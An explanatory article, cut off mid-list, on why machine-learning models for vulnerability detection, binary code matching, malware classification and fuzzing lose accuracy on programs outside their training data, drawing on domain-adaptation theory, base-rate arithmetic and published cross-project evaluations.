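# Why security models trained on some programs often fail on others, and what that means for machine learning in software security

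## What it means for a security model to transfer to a new program

Security researchers use machine learning to find flaws in source code, recognise pieces of compiled programs and choose inputs for automated testing. A model for any of these jobs learns from examples in a set of programs. It transfers to a program outside that set, called the target program, if it remains accurate enough to be useful there without further training.

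Suppose a team trains a flaw detector on the source code of Chrome, Google's browser, and then runs it on PostgreSQL, a widely used database server. *Memory safety*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, attributes around 70% of the browser's serious security bugs to memory mistakes. Half of those are use-after-free bugs, in which code keeps using memory after the program has released it. The detector's training data therefore includes a lot of memory handling, but PostgreSQL has its own rules for handling memory.

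Ordinary C code requests memory with malloc, which returns the null pointer (NULL) when memory runs out. PostgreSQL code calls palloc instead. According to PostgreSQL's *Memory Context System Design Overview*, palloc by default stops the operation with an error and never returns NULL. Each piece of memory also belongs to a "context", and the server frees whole contexts at once, for example at the end of a query. *The PostgreSQL C Dialect*, a page on the PostgreSQL wiki, describes one allocator that cannot free individual pieces.

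Suppose the detector has correctly learned from C libraries inside the browser that an allocation is a flaw if it lacks a NULL check or if nothing frees it. If it treats PostgreSQL's palloc as another malloc, both rules produce false alarms throughout the server. It can also miss flaws such as passing a null pointer to pfree, which is unsafe even though the standard free function accepts one. Whether a PostgreSQL function leaks memory can depend on which memory context is current when it runs, and its caller may have chosen that context elsewhere in the code.

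The server also has real flaws. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2023-5869* (2023) describes missing overflow checks in the code that modifies SQL arrays, which let a logged-in user write arbitrary bytes into the server's memory. The CVE Program's *About CVE* defines a CVE record as the entry for one publicly disclosed vulnerability, and CVE-2023-5869 is the catalogue number of this flaw's entry. A CWE number identifies a type of weakness that can occur in any product. *CVE-2023-5869* (2023) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, classifies this flaw as CWE-190, integer overflow.

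MITRE's *New to CWE*, the introduction to its list of weakness types, says that developers with vastly different coding practices can all introduce the same type of weakness. This is why a detector trained on one program might work on another. But each example the detector processes shows the weakness only as one project wrote it.

### What the models read, and who labels the examples

Most of the work on source code uses function-level detectors, which are classifiers that take one function as input and label it vulnerable or safe. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed these models. Some represent the function as a sequence of tokens, the words and symbols of the code, while others use a graph that combines its syntax with the order of execution and the flow of data. The models usually output a score, which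 is compared with a cut-off to decide the label.

Most labels for this task come from past fixes. Researchers find the commit (a recorded change to a repository) that fixed a known flaw, then label the function vulnerable as it stood before the commit and safe as it stood afterwards. The two versions form a vulnerable–patched pair. Static analysis tools and human reviewers also supply labels, though Steenhoek and colleagues warn that automatic labelling introduces errors and manual labelling is slow. Google (2022) observed that use-after-free flaws in Chrome are rarely one programmer's mistake; one person makes reasonable assumptions about how some code will work, and a later change breaks them. A detector that reads one function may have only part of such a flaw in its input, however much labelled data it was trained on.

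Compiled code is harder to read than source code because the compiler discards most names and comments. A different compiler or optimisation setting can also turn the same source into quite different instructions. A matching model is meant to recognise the same function despite those differences, so that an analyst who knows a library function is flawed can look for it in a device's firmware, where no source is available. One such model, *SAFE* (2018), takes the list of assembly instructions in a function and outputs a vector, which is a row of numbers. It counts two functions as similar if different compilers produced them from the same source. Such systems commonly compare two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

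Labels for binary code similarity are easy to produce because nobody has to judge whether the code is safe. *Binary Code Similarity Detection via Graph Contrastive Learning on Intermediate Representations* (2024) compiles each project in several ways and marks two functions as a match when their source file and function name agree.

Other models classify whole compiled files, typically as malicious or benign. *EMBER2024* (2025) is a dataset of 3,238,315 such files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) lists some of the features a classifier reads from these files: header fields, properties of the digital signature, and matches against 76 string patterns. The labels usually come from antivirus verdicts, so malware that antivirus products miss may be mislabeled. *EMBER2024* keeps a separate "challenge"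 set of files that no product detected at first. Every malware sample is in a sense a new program, so the equivalent of testing on an unseen project is testing on an unseen malware family or on samples from a later year.

A fuzzer is a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs to provoke crashes. It starts from a few sample inputs, called seeds, and keeps altering them. In *NEUZZ* (2018), a neural network helps choose the alterations. The network reads the bytes of an input and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each edge, which is a jump between two blocks of the program's code. The fuzzer then changes the bytes that most affect those numbers. As *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) describes, the network trains on inputs labeled with the edges they trigger, which a tool records when the program runs.

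That makes labels plentiful, but it also limits the network to one program. If its 512th output stands for a particular jump in an image parser, that output has no meaning for a database server such as PostgreSQL. A source-code detector can still analyze PostgreSQL, though its answer may be wrong, whereas this network has to be retrained before it can give any answer.

### Mixed-project and cross-project tests

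How well a model appears to transfer depends heavily on how researchers split their data. Suppose a dataset has 30 functions, ten each from a browser, a database server and an image library. In a mixed-project test, the researcher picks, say, six of the 30 at random for testing. In a cross-project test, the researcher keeps one whole project out of training and tests the model on it.

| | Browser | Database server | Image library |
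|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-project test (one possible draw) | 8 train, 2 test | 7 train, 3 test | 9 train, 1 test |
| Cross-project test | 10 train | 10 test | 10 train |

With six test places and ten functions per project, the shuffle always leaves at least four functions from every project in training. The training data therefore always includes examples of the tested project's house style, such as its names, allocators and error messages. In the cross-project test, the training data includes nothing from the database server. A single left-out project may be unusually easy or hard, so the researcher can repeat the test with each project left out in turn. Real datasets allow larger versions of this test. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026), for instance, sets aside 95 projects at random.

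Shuffling the functions before splitting them can put near-copies, as well as a program's style, in both the training and test sets. Suppose two of the browser's ten functions differ only in the name of one variable. If one of them lands in the test set, the other 29 functions fill 24 training places and five test places, so its near-copy is in the training set with probability 24/29, or 83%. The model can then classify the test function correctly because it has memorized the near-copy.

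Real datasets acquire such copies in several ways. *BioDefect* (2026) shows how ordinary collection methods store many identical copies of one function. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) describes a vulnerability that entered a dataset twice and ended up on both sides of the split. Looser copies arise when one commit repairs several functions. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) keeps only one function from each such commit because the functions share a root cause.

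Duplicate code can lower a model's score as well as raise it. *R+R* (2025) distinguishes duplicates within one set, which can push a score either way, from duplicates across training and test sets, which leak answers. In a vulnerable–patched pair, the two versions may differ by a single line but carry opposite labels, so a model that has memorised the patched version will probably label the vulnerable one safe.

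Splitting by project removes most but not all of this leakage. Browsers often include their own copy of an image library's source code, known as a vendored copy. If the browser is in the training set and the image library is in the test set, the same function again appears in both.

*Beyond the Diff* (2026) deals with this by grouping near-copies before it splits the data. It breaks each function into overlapping runs of five tokens and links two functions if they share at least 80% of the distinct runs found in either. For example, a function of 200 tokens has 196 such runs. Renaming a variable that occurs three times, well spaced, changes 15 of them. The two versions then share 181 of 211 runs, or about 86%, so the method groups them. If the variable occurs ten times, 50 runs change and the overlap falls to about 59%, so the method misses the copy, at least if the tokens keep their original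 names.

Splitting data at random can mean training a model on code from 2023 and testing it on code from 2019, which no real user could do. Leaving out whole projects does not by itself prevent this. Some datasets therefore offer several splits. *JavaVulBench* (2026) provides a random split, one by project and one by date.

A mixed-project test estimates how well a model will do on more functions from the projects it was trained on. This is useful to a company that trains a detector on its own code and keeps using it there, although splitting the data by date would match the company's situation more closely. It is the wrong test for anyone who plans to download a detector and run it on a new project.

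### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose the browser detector examines 1,000 functions of the database server, of which 20 are in fact vulnerable.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Safe | 48 | 932 | 980 |

Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable (12 of 60, or 20%). Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags (12 of 20, or 60%). The false-positive rate is the share of safe functions that it flags (48 of 980, or 4.9%). Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right (944 of 1,000, or 94.4%).

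F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.20 × 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.30

Accuracy is misleading here because a detector that passed every function without reading it would score 98% and find no flaws. Precision is closest to the experience of a reviewer, who in this case reads 60 functions to find 12 flaws. Lowering the cut-off score makes the detector flag more functions, which can raise recall but never lower it, and usually lowers precision.

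F1 also needs careful interpretation because it depends on the base rate, the share of examined functions that are vulnerable. In the two datasets that Steenhoek and colleagues used, that share is about half (Devign) and just under 6% (MSR). When half the functions are vulnerable, a detector that flags every function gets an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.6 is worse than flagging everything. The base rate matters for matching models too, since true matches are rare among all possible pairs of functions. Fuzzers are usually judged by the bugs they find and by edge coverage, the number of distinct edges that a set of inputs has triggered.

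### Three ways of meeting a new program

The team with the browser detector could run it on PostgreSQL unchanged. This takes almost no work per program, but the results depend entirely on how well the detector transfers.

It could also retrain the detector on PostgreSQL, usually by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of data. PostgreSQL's history suggests why that might help. The 2023 flaw followed a related one, CVE-2021-32027, whose fix covered some attacks of the same kind but missed others. A detector fine-tuned on the 2021 fix would have learned from an example closely related to the later flaw.

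Few projects have such a history, though. *Cross-Project Bug Localization* (2026), on the related task of tracing a bug report to the source file at fault, points out that a project gathers labelled data only by tracking repairs for years, and that many projects start with none. A vulnerability detector needs security repairs, which are scarcer still. This is much less of a problem for a fuzzer, which makes its own labels by running the program.

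The team could instead set its detector aside and use a general-purpose language model, one trained on broad text and code, without training it on PostgreSQL's labelled flaws. Such a model can work as an agent, using tools to open files and run code. Its training data need not include PostgreSQL's memory rules, because the agent can open the design overview in the server's source tree and read that palloc never returns NULL. Some form of AI-assisted searching is already common. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November, about twice the total for all of 2025, and that the firm's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm sees to AI.

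It is hard to test whether a general-purpose model transfers to PostgreSQL, because the program's source is public and the model has very likely seen it in training, perhaps along with the fixes for its old flaws. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, lists this as one way test data leaks. Testers who did not train the model cannot leave a project out of its training set, but they can use flaws that became public after the model's training data ends, or keep the test set private.

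## What learning theory predicts

Learning theorists describe a program by the examples it yields. Let X be what a detector reads, such as the text of one function, and let Y be the label, 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe. Each program has its own joint distribution P(X, Y), which can be split in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(X) is how often each text occurs, and P(Y) is the base rate of vulnerable functions. P(Y | X) is the chance that a function with a given text is vulnerable, and P(X | Y) is how often each text occurs among vulnerable functions and among safe ones. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists three main types of distribution shift, distinguished by which of these factors change.

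### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. Suppose a detector is trained on a browser that copies memory with memcpy(dst, src, n), then applied to a program that does the same through its own macro, COPY_BYTES(dst, src, n). An unchecked length is equally dangerous in both, but the macro wasn't in the training data, so the detector may not treat the two as the same operation. New function names and interfaces cause the same problem.

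In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. Vulnerable functions in the training data resemble those in the target program, and the same is true of safe functions, but the proportion of vulnerable functions differs. It might be one in 20 in the training data and only one in 1,000 in the target program.

In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same text gets a different label. The statements `p = get_mem(n); p[0] = 0;` are safe if `get_mem` stops with an error when memory runs out, as PostgreSQL's `palloc` does by default. If `get_mem` returns `NULL` instead, the second statement writes through a null pointer.

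A new program usually brings some of each type of shift, and the types are not fully separate. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) points out that when the label causes the input, as when someone's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7, any change in P(Y) also changes P(Y | X). Code fits this pattern only partly. A programmer's mistake shapes the text of a function, but whether that text is a flaw can also depend on code elsewhere.

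### The Ben-David bound

How much accuracy can a detector lose on a new program? The standard answer is an upper limit that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for any two-way classifier h:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

S (the source) stands for the training programs and T for the target program. ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of functions that h gets wrong in each.

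The middle term measures how much the source and target inputs differ, without using labels. Any two classifiers that the training method could produce may disagree more often on one set of inputs than on the other. Half the divergence, ½ d(S, T), is the largest such gap in disagreement rates over all pairs of classifiers, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two programs that any single available classifier can achieve. If λ is large, no available classifier works well on both.

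The bound follows from comparing h with the best joint classifier, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½ d(S, T) more often than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½ d(S, T) plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors on the source and target. With a source error of 0.04, a half-divergence of 0.10 and a λ of 0.03, the target error is at most 0.17.

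Measured values are rarely so favorable. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell source examples from target examples. Suppose this classifier separates browser functions from PostgreSQL functions with a 5% error rate on each. The half-divergence is then at least 1 − (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.90, so the bound allows the detector to be wrong on 90% of PostgreSQL's functions. But the second classifier may have relied only on the word `palloc` or on variable-naming habits, which need not affect the detector's ability to find an integer overflow. The bound covers the worst pair of classifiers, and a flexible neural network can represent a great many pairs.

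λ has a different problem, which is that nobody can measure it without labels from the target program. As Ben-David and colleagues note, anyone with enough target labels to estimate it would not need to adapt a source classifier in the first place.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, tried to compute guarantees of this kind for neural networks that classified digits and chest X-rays. They chose four bounds that looked promising and built both tasks so that every kind of target image could also occur in the source data. All four bounds still came out above 1, so they guaranteed nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Some fell to useful values when the calculation started from a network already trained on part of the data. Code is a harder case because the source data may lack functions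 that the target program uses. A browser's code, for example, may never call palloc.

That lack of overlap also makes concept shift hard to define. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) replaces λ with the average difference between the two programs' labelling rules. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this difference has no definite value where the inputs do not overlap. For example, if no function in the browser calls palloc, the browser's labelling rule is undefined for functions that do. The 2026 paper instead pairs source examples with target examples, mostly nearby ones, and compares the labels within each pair. The target error then exceeds the source error by at most a multiple of the average distance between paired examples plus a multiple of the average difference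 between their labels.

Their bound can be estimated from labelled samples, and they test it on enzymes and images. It is awkward for vulnerability detection because the multiplier on distance depends on how sharply the classifier's output can change between similar inputs. A good detector must give different answers for vulnerable code and its patched version, which may differ by one line, so its multiplier will be large unless the model represents the two versions as far apart.

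Even a tight bound would leave out much of what a security team wants to know, because it limits only the overall error rate, which can be low even if the detector finds no flaws.

Still, the bound can be useful for comparing possible training sets. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one type of product, then tested them on another. They had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers, but error was higher when the training products were further from the target by their estimate. One could estimate the distance between two programs in the same way, without labelling any functions.

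### When the function does not contain the answer

Concept shift can set a minimum error that no amount of training data removes. Consider this C function:

```c
void set_name(struct user *u, const char *s, size_t n) {
    memcpy(u->name, s, n);
}
```

In program A, every caller first checks that n is no larger than the space in u->name. In program B, one caller takes n directly from a network packet, so an attacker can write past the end of u->name. A function-level detector receives the same text both times and gives the same answer, so it is wrong about one of the two programs.

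Suppose that texts like this, identical in A and B but with opposite labels, make up the same 3% of each program's functions. Any classifier that reads only the function then has error rates on A and B that add up to at least 0.03, so λ is at least 0.03. If 5% of B's functions are vulnerable, including those 3%, even a detector that is perfect on A misses three in five of B's flaws.

If callers check the length in 70% of the programs that contain set_name, the best answer for a new program is "safe", and it is wrong 30% of the time. More examples would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not lower that error rate.

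Zhao and colleagues give a numerical example with the same structure. Their source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½, and their target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" labels every input in both domains correctly. They move the source inputs up by one and the target inputs down by one, so that both fill the range from 0 to 1. The two sets of inputs now match, but every point has opposite labels in the two domains, so any classifier's error rates on the two domains add up to 1. Cutting a function out of its program can do the same to code. Programs A and B are easy to tell apart when whole, but the difference that matters is in their callers, which the cut removes.

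Real flaws often have this form. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) describes a function in TensorFlow Lite, a library for running machine-learning models on small devices, that divides by its argument num_splits. The function crashes if num_splits is zero, but its code does not show whether any caller can pass zero. In the image library JasPer, several buffer overflows depend on whether one macro is defined and on the value of another. Risse and colleagues judged that more than 90% of functions in the most used datasets cannot be classified without such outside information.

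One way around the argument is to use the differences between programs, since their functions are rarely identical. If program B's coding style is recognizable in its functions, a detector can learn to treat length arguments in B as more likely to be unsafe. But it needs labelled examples from B to learn this, so the method can score well on a mixed-project test without helping on a cross-project test.

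The other is to change what the label means. Static analysts, who study code without running it, distinguish manifest bugs, which are wrong whatever the callers do, from latent bugs, which depend on what the callers pass in. If "vulnerable" meant "unsafe for some argument that the function accepts", set_name would have the same label in both programs. Some teams might want such a detector to show them where to add defensive checks. Anyone using it to find exploitable flaws would have to examine the callers of every flagged function, and in A they would find nothing.

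### The effect of the base rate

Now suppose that the detector transfers as well as anyone could ask. It finds 80% of vulnerable functions (recall r = 0.80) and flags 5% of safe ones (false-positive rate f = 0.05) in every program. If π is the base rate, its precision is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

For a program with 100,000 functions, this gives:

| Base rate | Vulnerable functions | Flaws flagged | False alarms | Precision |
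|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

With the same detector, a reviewer sees one false alarm for every 16 real flaws at a base rate of 50%, but 62 false alarms for every real flaw at a base rate of 0.1%.

This table can hold recall and the false-positive rate fixed because Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that neither changes under pure label shift. Label shift assumes that vulnerable functions look the same as before, and so do safe ones. Since the detector's output depends only on a function's text, it flags the same fraction of each group. If the functions also change, recall may fall or the false-positive rate may rise, and either change would lower precision further.

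Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about systems that watch computers for attacks, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is their limiting factor. In the table's bottom row, for example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 1.6% to 2.0%. To make half of the alarms real, the team would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.08%.

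A team that knows the new base rate can adjust the cut-off score to suit it. Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate this rate, π, from unlabelled examples. The share of functions that the detector flags is rπ + f(1 − π), so π = (flagged share − f) / (r − f). If the detector flags 5.75% of a new program's functions, the estimate is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 1%.

The method assumes pure label shift. If unfamiliar macros raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 6%, the detector flags 6.74% of functions and the estimate is 2.3%, more than twice the true figure. The team could easily mistake the extra false alarms for a sign that the program is more vulnerable.

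Differences in base rate also limit a popular way of dealing with covariate shift, which is to train a model on features whose distribution is the same in source and target. A detector that uses only such features must flag the same share of functions in both. If half of one program's functions are vulnerable and 1% of the other's are, the detector's error rates on the two programs must add up to at least 0.49. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit that also applies when the feature distributions match only partly. When they trained a network this way on images of digits, its accuracy on the target rose and then fell while its accuracy on the source kept improving.

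### What Rice's theorem does not explain

Some writers on security appeal to a much older result, Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem about semantic properties, which concern what a program does rather than how its text looks. As *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) puts the theorem, every such property is undecidable unless it is true of all programs or false of all programs. Undecidable means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) uses the theorem to argue that a complete list of vulnerabilities will not be possible.

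Failed transfer means that a detector has a higher error rate on programs outside its training set than on programs in it. The undecidability of vulnerability cannot explain this difference, because the theorem applies equally to both groups.

The theorem also concerns a single algorithm that must handle every possible program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) warns against reading the theorem as a claim that no machine can decide a particular case. For any finite set of programs, including a training or test set, an algorithm could look up the right answers in a table, though somebody would have to work them out first.

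Rice's theorem implies that a detector that always returns an answer must be wrong about some programs, but it does not establish how many, or whether anyone would ever write them. It does not rule out a detector that is right about every function in PostgreSQL. It could be argued that the theorem still explains why models do worse on new programs, because a model can memorise the answers for its training programs but has to analyse new ones, and the theorem limits analysis. In this argument, though, memorisation explains the loss, and the theorem adds only that some error will always remain.

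Many flaws that tools miss are not hard to recognize once someone looks in the right place. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity* mentions a one-line division by zero in Suricata, a network intrusion detector. A careful manual audit found it after years of fuzzing had missed it.

### Where theory leaves room for improvement

Wider training data should help with covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues extend their bound to several sources and show that a mixture can be closer to the target than any single source. A browser, a mail server and an embedded database may between them contain most of PostgreSQL's coding patterns, even if none of the three resembles PostgreSQL. A detector trained on the mixture can only benefit if some classifier does well on both the mixture and the target, so adding programs does not help with functions like set_name.

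Giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target is risky. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that two tasks can look identical in the available data even though this weighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other. Only labels from the target would show which case applies.

Data from other programs (the source) can make a model worse once there are enough labelled examples from the program it will be used on (the target). In the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, the threshold is roughly C/A² labelled target examples, where C measures how flexible the classifier is and A is the total difference between source and target. For values close to those of their review data (C = 1,601 and A = 0.715), the threshold is about 3,130. Above it, the bound on target error is lowest when training ignores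 the source, even if source data is unlimited. Halving the difference between the programs quadruples the threshold. The figure of 3,130 does not carry over to a large neural network, but the pattern suggests that other programs' flaws help most when a project has few labelled flaws of its own.

Giving the detector more context addresses concept shift directly. If its input includes the callers of set_name, it no longer receives the same input from programs A and B, so a single rule can be right about both. But the longer input also contains more of each program's own names and structure, which can increase the divergence. It also increases the number of possible inputs. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very favourable assumptions. Most of those examples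 can be unlabelled ones from the target program, which are easy to collect if it is open source.

The extra context is therefore most useful if the model can reduce it to features tied to what the program does. One such feature is whether a copy can receive a length larger than its destination. This means the same in a browser and a database server, whether the code uses memcpy or COPY_BYTES. Such a feature lowers the divergence by removing differences in style, and keeps λ low by preserving the fact that decides the label. Replacing every name with a placeholder also lowers the divergence, but it doesn't keep λ low, because memcpy and a bounds-checked copy function would look the same and create new cases where one input needs two labels.

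## Tests on projects left out of training

Researchers were testing models on unfamiliar programs before deep learning reached software security. In *Cross-project defect prediction*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) tried to predict ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. They trained a model on each of 28 versions of 12 programs and tested it on every version of the other programs, which made 622 pairs. They counted a prediction as successful if its precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. Only 3.4% of the pairs, about 21, met that standard.

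Each of those models learned from one version of one program. Later detectors learned from dozens or hundreds of projects, which might make them work much better on a new one.

### Deep-learning detectors, 2020 to 2024

By 2020, papers reported accuracies of up to 95% for deep-learning vulnerability detectors. That year, in *Deep learning based vulnerability detection*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues tested such detectors under realistic conditions, and performance dropped by more than 50%. Some of the detectors had learned from synthetic code, which consists of short programs written to contain a known flaw. The training data also had many duplicates and an unrealistic share of vulnerable functions. The detectors often relied on specific variable and function names.

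The team built a dataset and a detector, both called ReVeal, to avoid these problems. But leakage is hard to avoid even for people looking for it. When Steenhoek and colleagues reproduced the detector, they fixed a data leak in its original evaluation, and its F1 on the Devign dataset was 0.56 instead of 0.64.

Moving from synthetic to real code changes far more than the project. Steenhoek and colleagues measured the effect of the project more directly, using the MSR dataset, also called BigVul. In each of five rounds, they set aside randomly chosen whole projects until they had at least 10,000 functions. They then set aside another 10,000 functions at random from the remaining projects, trained on most of the rest, and tested each trained model on both sets. Every model had a higher F1 on the projects seen in training, by 0.11 on average and 0.32 at most. In a separate experiment, retraining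 a model with a different random seed typically changed its F1 by about 0.03, so the average gap is probably not noise.

One of the detectors, LineVul, is a fine-tuned version of CodeBERT, a 125-million-parameter language model for code. Its scores on left-out projects varied widely between the five rounds, so a single draw of projects can give a misleading result.

The same team also tested whether more varied training data helps. They trained one set of models on 76,000 functions from Chrome alone and another on 76,000 functions from about 51 other projects. Variety did not help, and five of the six models had a higher median score when trained only on Chrome. The paper does not make clear whether the test sets excluded Chrome's own functions. If they did not, the Chrome-trained models had an unfair advantage.

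Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) used many more projects in *DIVERSEVUL*. They merged a new dataset with five earlier ones to get about 524,000 functions from 933 projects, and kept 95 randomly chosen projects for testing. One of their detectors, based on a small language model called CodeT5 Small, had an F1 of 49% on new functions from the training projects and 9.4% on functions from the left-out projects. The best of the 22 detectors they trained this way reached only 11.9% on the left-out projects.

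Part of this fall comes from a lower base rate of vulnerable functions. The published scores imply that about 3.6% of functions in the left-out projects were vulnerable, against 7.9% in a random split of the merged data. On that random split, CodeT5 Small found 42.2% of vulnerable functions and flagged 3.9% of safe ones, for an F1 of 45%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, but only 3.6% of functions vulnerable, its F1 would have been about 34%. The rest of the fall comes from a loss of ability, as the model found only 7.2% of vulnerable functions in the left-out projects. It also flagged fewer safe ones (1.8%), so its main problem on unfamiliar code was flagging very little.

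Giving errors on vulnerable functions more weight in training partly corrected this. It raised CodeT5 Small's recall on the left-out projects to 17.5% and its F1 to 17.2%, though that F1 is still far below the model's F1 on familiar projects.

Unlike Steenhoek and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found some benefit from more diverse training data. Adding their new dataset brought in 295 more projects and raised F1 on the left-out projects for ten of the eleven model designs. But the larger training set also had more functions, whereas the Chrome comparison kept the number of functions fixed. Some gains were tiny, such as from 9.66% to 9.73% for one model.

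Detectors score even lower when tested on whole codebases, although this doesn't measure how well they transfer to new projects. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) introduced Real-Vul, a dataset built from ten projects in BigVul, including Chromium and Linux. Its test set contains the most recently fixed fifth of the known flaws, plus all the other functions in a later snapshot of each project. Only 1,110 of the roughly 914,000 functions in the test set, or 0.12%, have a known flaw. LineVul's F1 was 90% on its original dataset and 2% on Real-Vul. The F1 of DeepWukong, which analyzes graphs of the dependencies between parts of a program, fell from 93% to 2%.

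This fall came from lower precision. LineVul raised 114,629 false alarms, about one for every eight functions without a known flaw, and because so few functions were vulnerable, its precision dropped to 1%. Its recall rose from 84% to 90%, probably in part because it had memorized some of the flaws, since it was trained on a random 80% of BigVul, the source of Real-Vul's flaws. Training LineVul on older code from the ten projects, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other functions, raised its F1 to 20%. The training and test data still came from the same projects, so the Real-Vul results show how hard it is to scan a whole program, even when the detector has been trained on code from that program.

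### Tests across datasets and on industrial code

In *Addressing the C/C++ Vulnerability Datasets Limitation* (2025), Curto, Giordano and Indelicato fine-tuned a small language model for code on each of three datasets, and then on all three merged. Each time, they compared a random split with a split by project.

| Dataset | F1, random split | F1, left-out projects |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 83.4% | 79.9% |
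| DiverseVul | 28.5% | 12.8% |
| MegaVul | 49.8% | 25.2% |
| All three merged | 53.9% | 26.2% |

F1 falls by about half in three of the four rows but hardly changes in the BigVul row. The BigVul row only covers transfer between projects within that dataset. When Curto and colleagues tested across datasets instead, F1 dropped to 14.2%.

In *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025), LineVul scored 91% after training and testing on BigVul, but the same trained model scored 13%, 2% and 0% on three other datasets. The most likely explanation is that the way BigVul's makers collected and labelled its code left clues in every project. A detector could use those clues on a left-out project without having learned much about flaws. Chen and colleagues give an independent reason to distrust the labels. They checked a small sample of BigVul's "vulnerable" functions by hand and found that only 25%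 had correct labels.

To avoid testing on older datasets, Lu and Lagaisse collected 200 flaws in Linux and Chromium that became public from May 2025 onwards, together with the other functions in the affected files. About 2% of the functions in this test set, VentiVul, are vulnerable, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 3.9%. They tried eight detectors trained on older data, and six scored within about half a point of that. The two best, at 6.9% and 8.7%, had been trained on BigVul, which includes older code from both Linux and Chromium. When given the vulnerable and patched versions of the same function, no detector classified both correctly in more than 5.3% of pairs.

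The same test included four open-weight language models that were released before May 2025 and had not been trained on the task. The best reached an F1 of 5.4%. These models were small by the standards of late 2026, and they were given one function at a time and could not look at the rest of the program.

Results on companies' private code are much rarer. In *Cross-Domain Evaluation of Transformer-Based Vulnerability Detection on Open & Industry Data*, Mock, Forrer and Russo (2025) fine-tuned one version of CodeBERT on industrial code and another on open-source code, then tested each on the other kind. The version trained on industrial code accurately detected flaws in industrial code but did worse on open-source programs. This may not matter to a company that scans only its own software.

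Transfer from open-source code to company code matters more than the reverse, since most companies have few labelled flaws and open-source examples are free. Mock and colleagues found that training on open-source data improved detection if they used a suitable form of undersampling, which here meant discarding some of the safe functions because they outnumber the vulnerable ones. They built the detector into a code-review tool called AI-DO and surveyed the company's IT staff on how useful it seemed.

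Better training data may also reduce the loss. *Data and Context Matter* (2026) reports that more varied and cleaner data improved detection, and that the resulting model outperformed others on unseen projects. It also reports a 6.8% improvement in recall on BigVul, but this is weak evidence of transfer because BigVul's left-out projects are easy.

### Separating new projects from new fixes and new dates

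A new project usually has an unfamiliar style and unfamiliar kinds of flaw, and its code is often newer. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) tried to measure the effects of these differences separately.

They assembled 8,065 pairs of C and C++ functions, each consisting of a vulnerable function and its patched version, covering seven types of memory and resource flaws. They deliberately left out all other safe functions. If a dataset contains 500 vulnerable functions from one project and 50 safe ones, a detector can score well by recognising the project. In paired data, every project has as many safe functions as vulnerable ones, so recognising the project doesn't help, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

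The team kept 845 pairs for testing, in five groups. From the published percentages, the groups work out as follows:

- 238 pairs drawn at random
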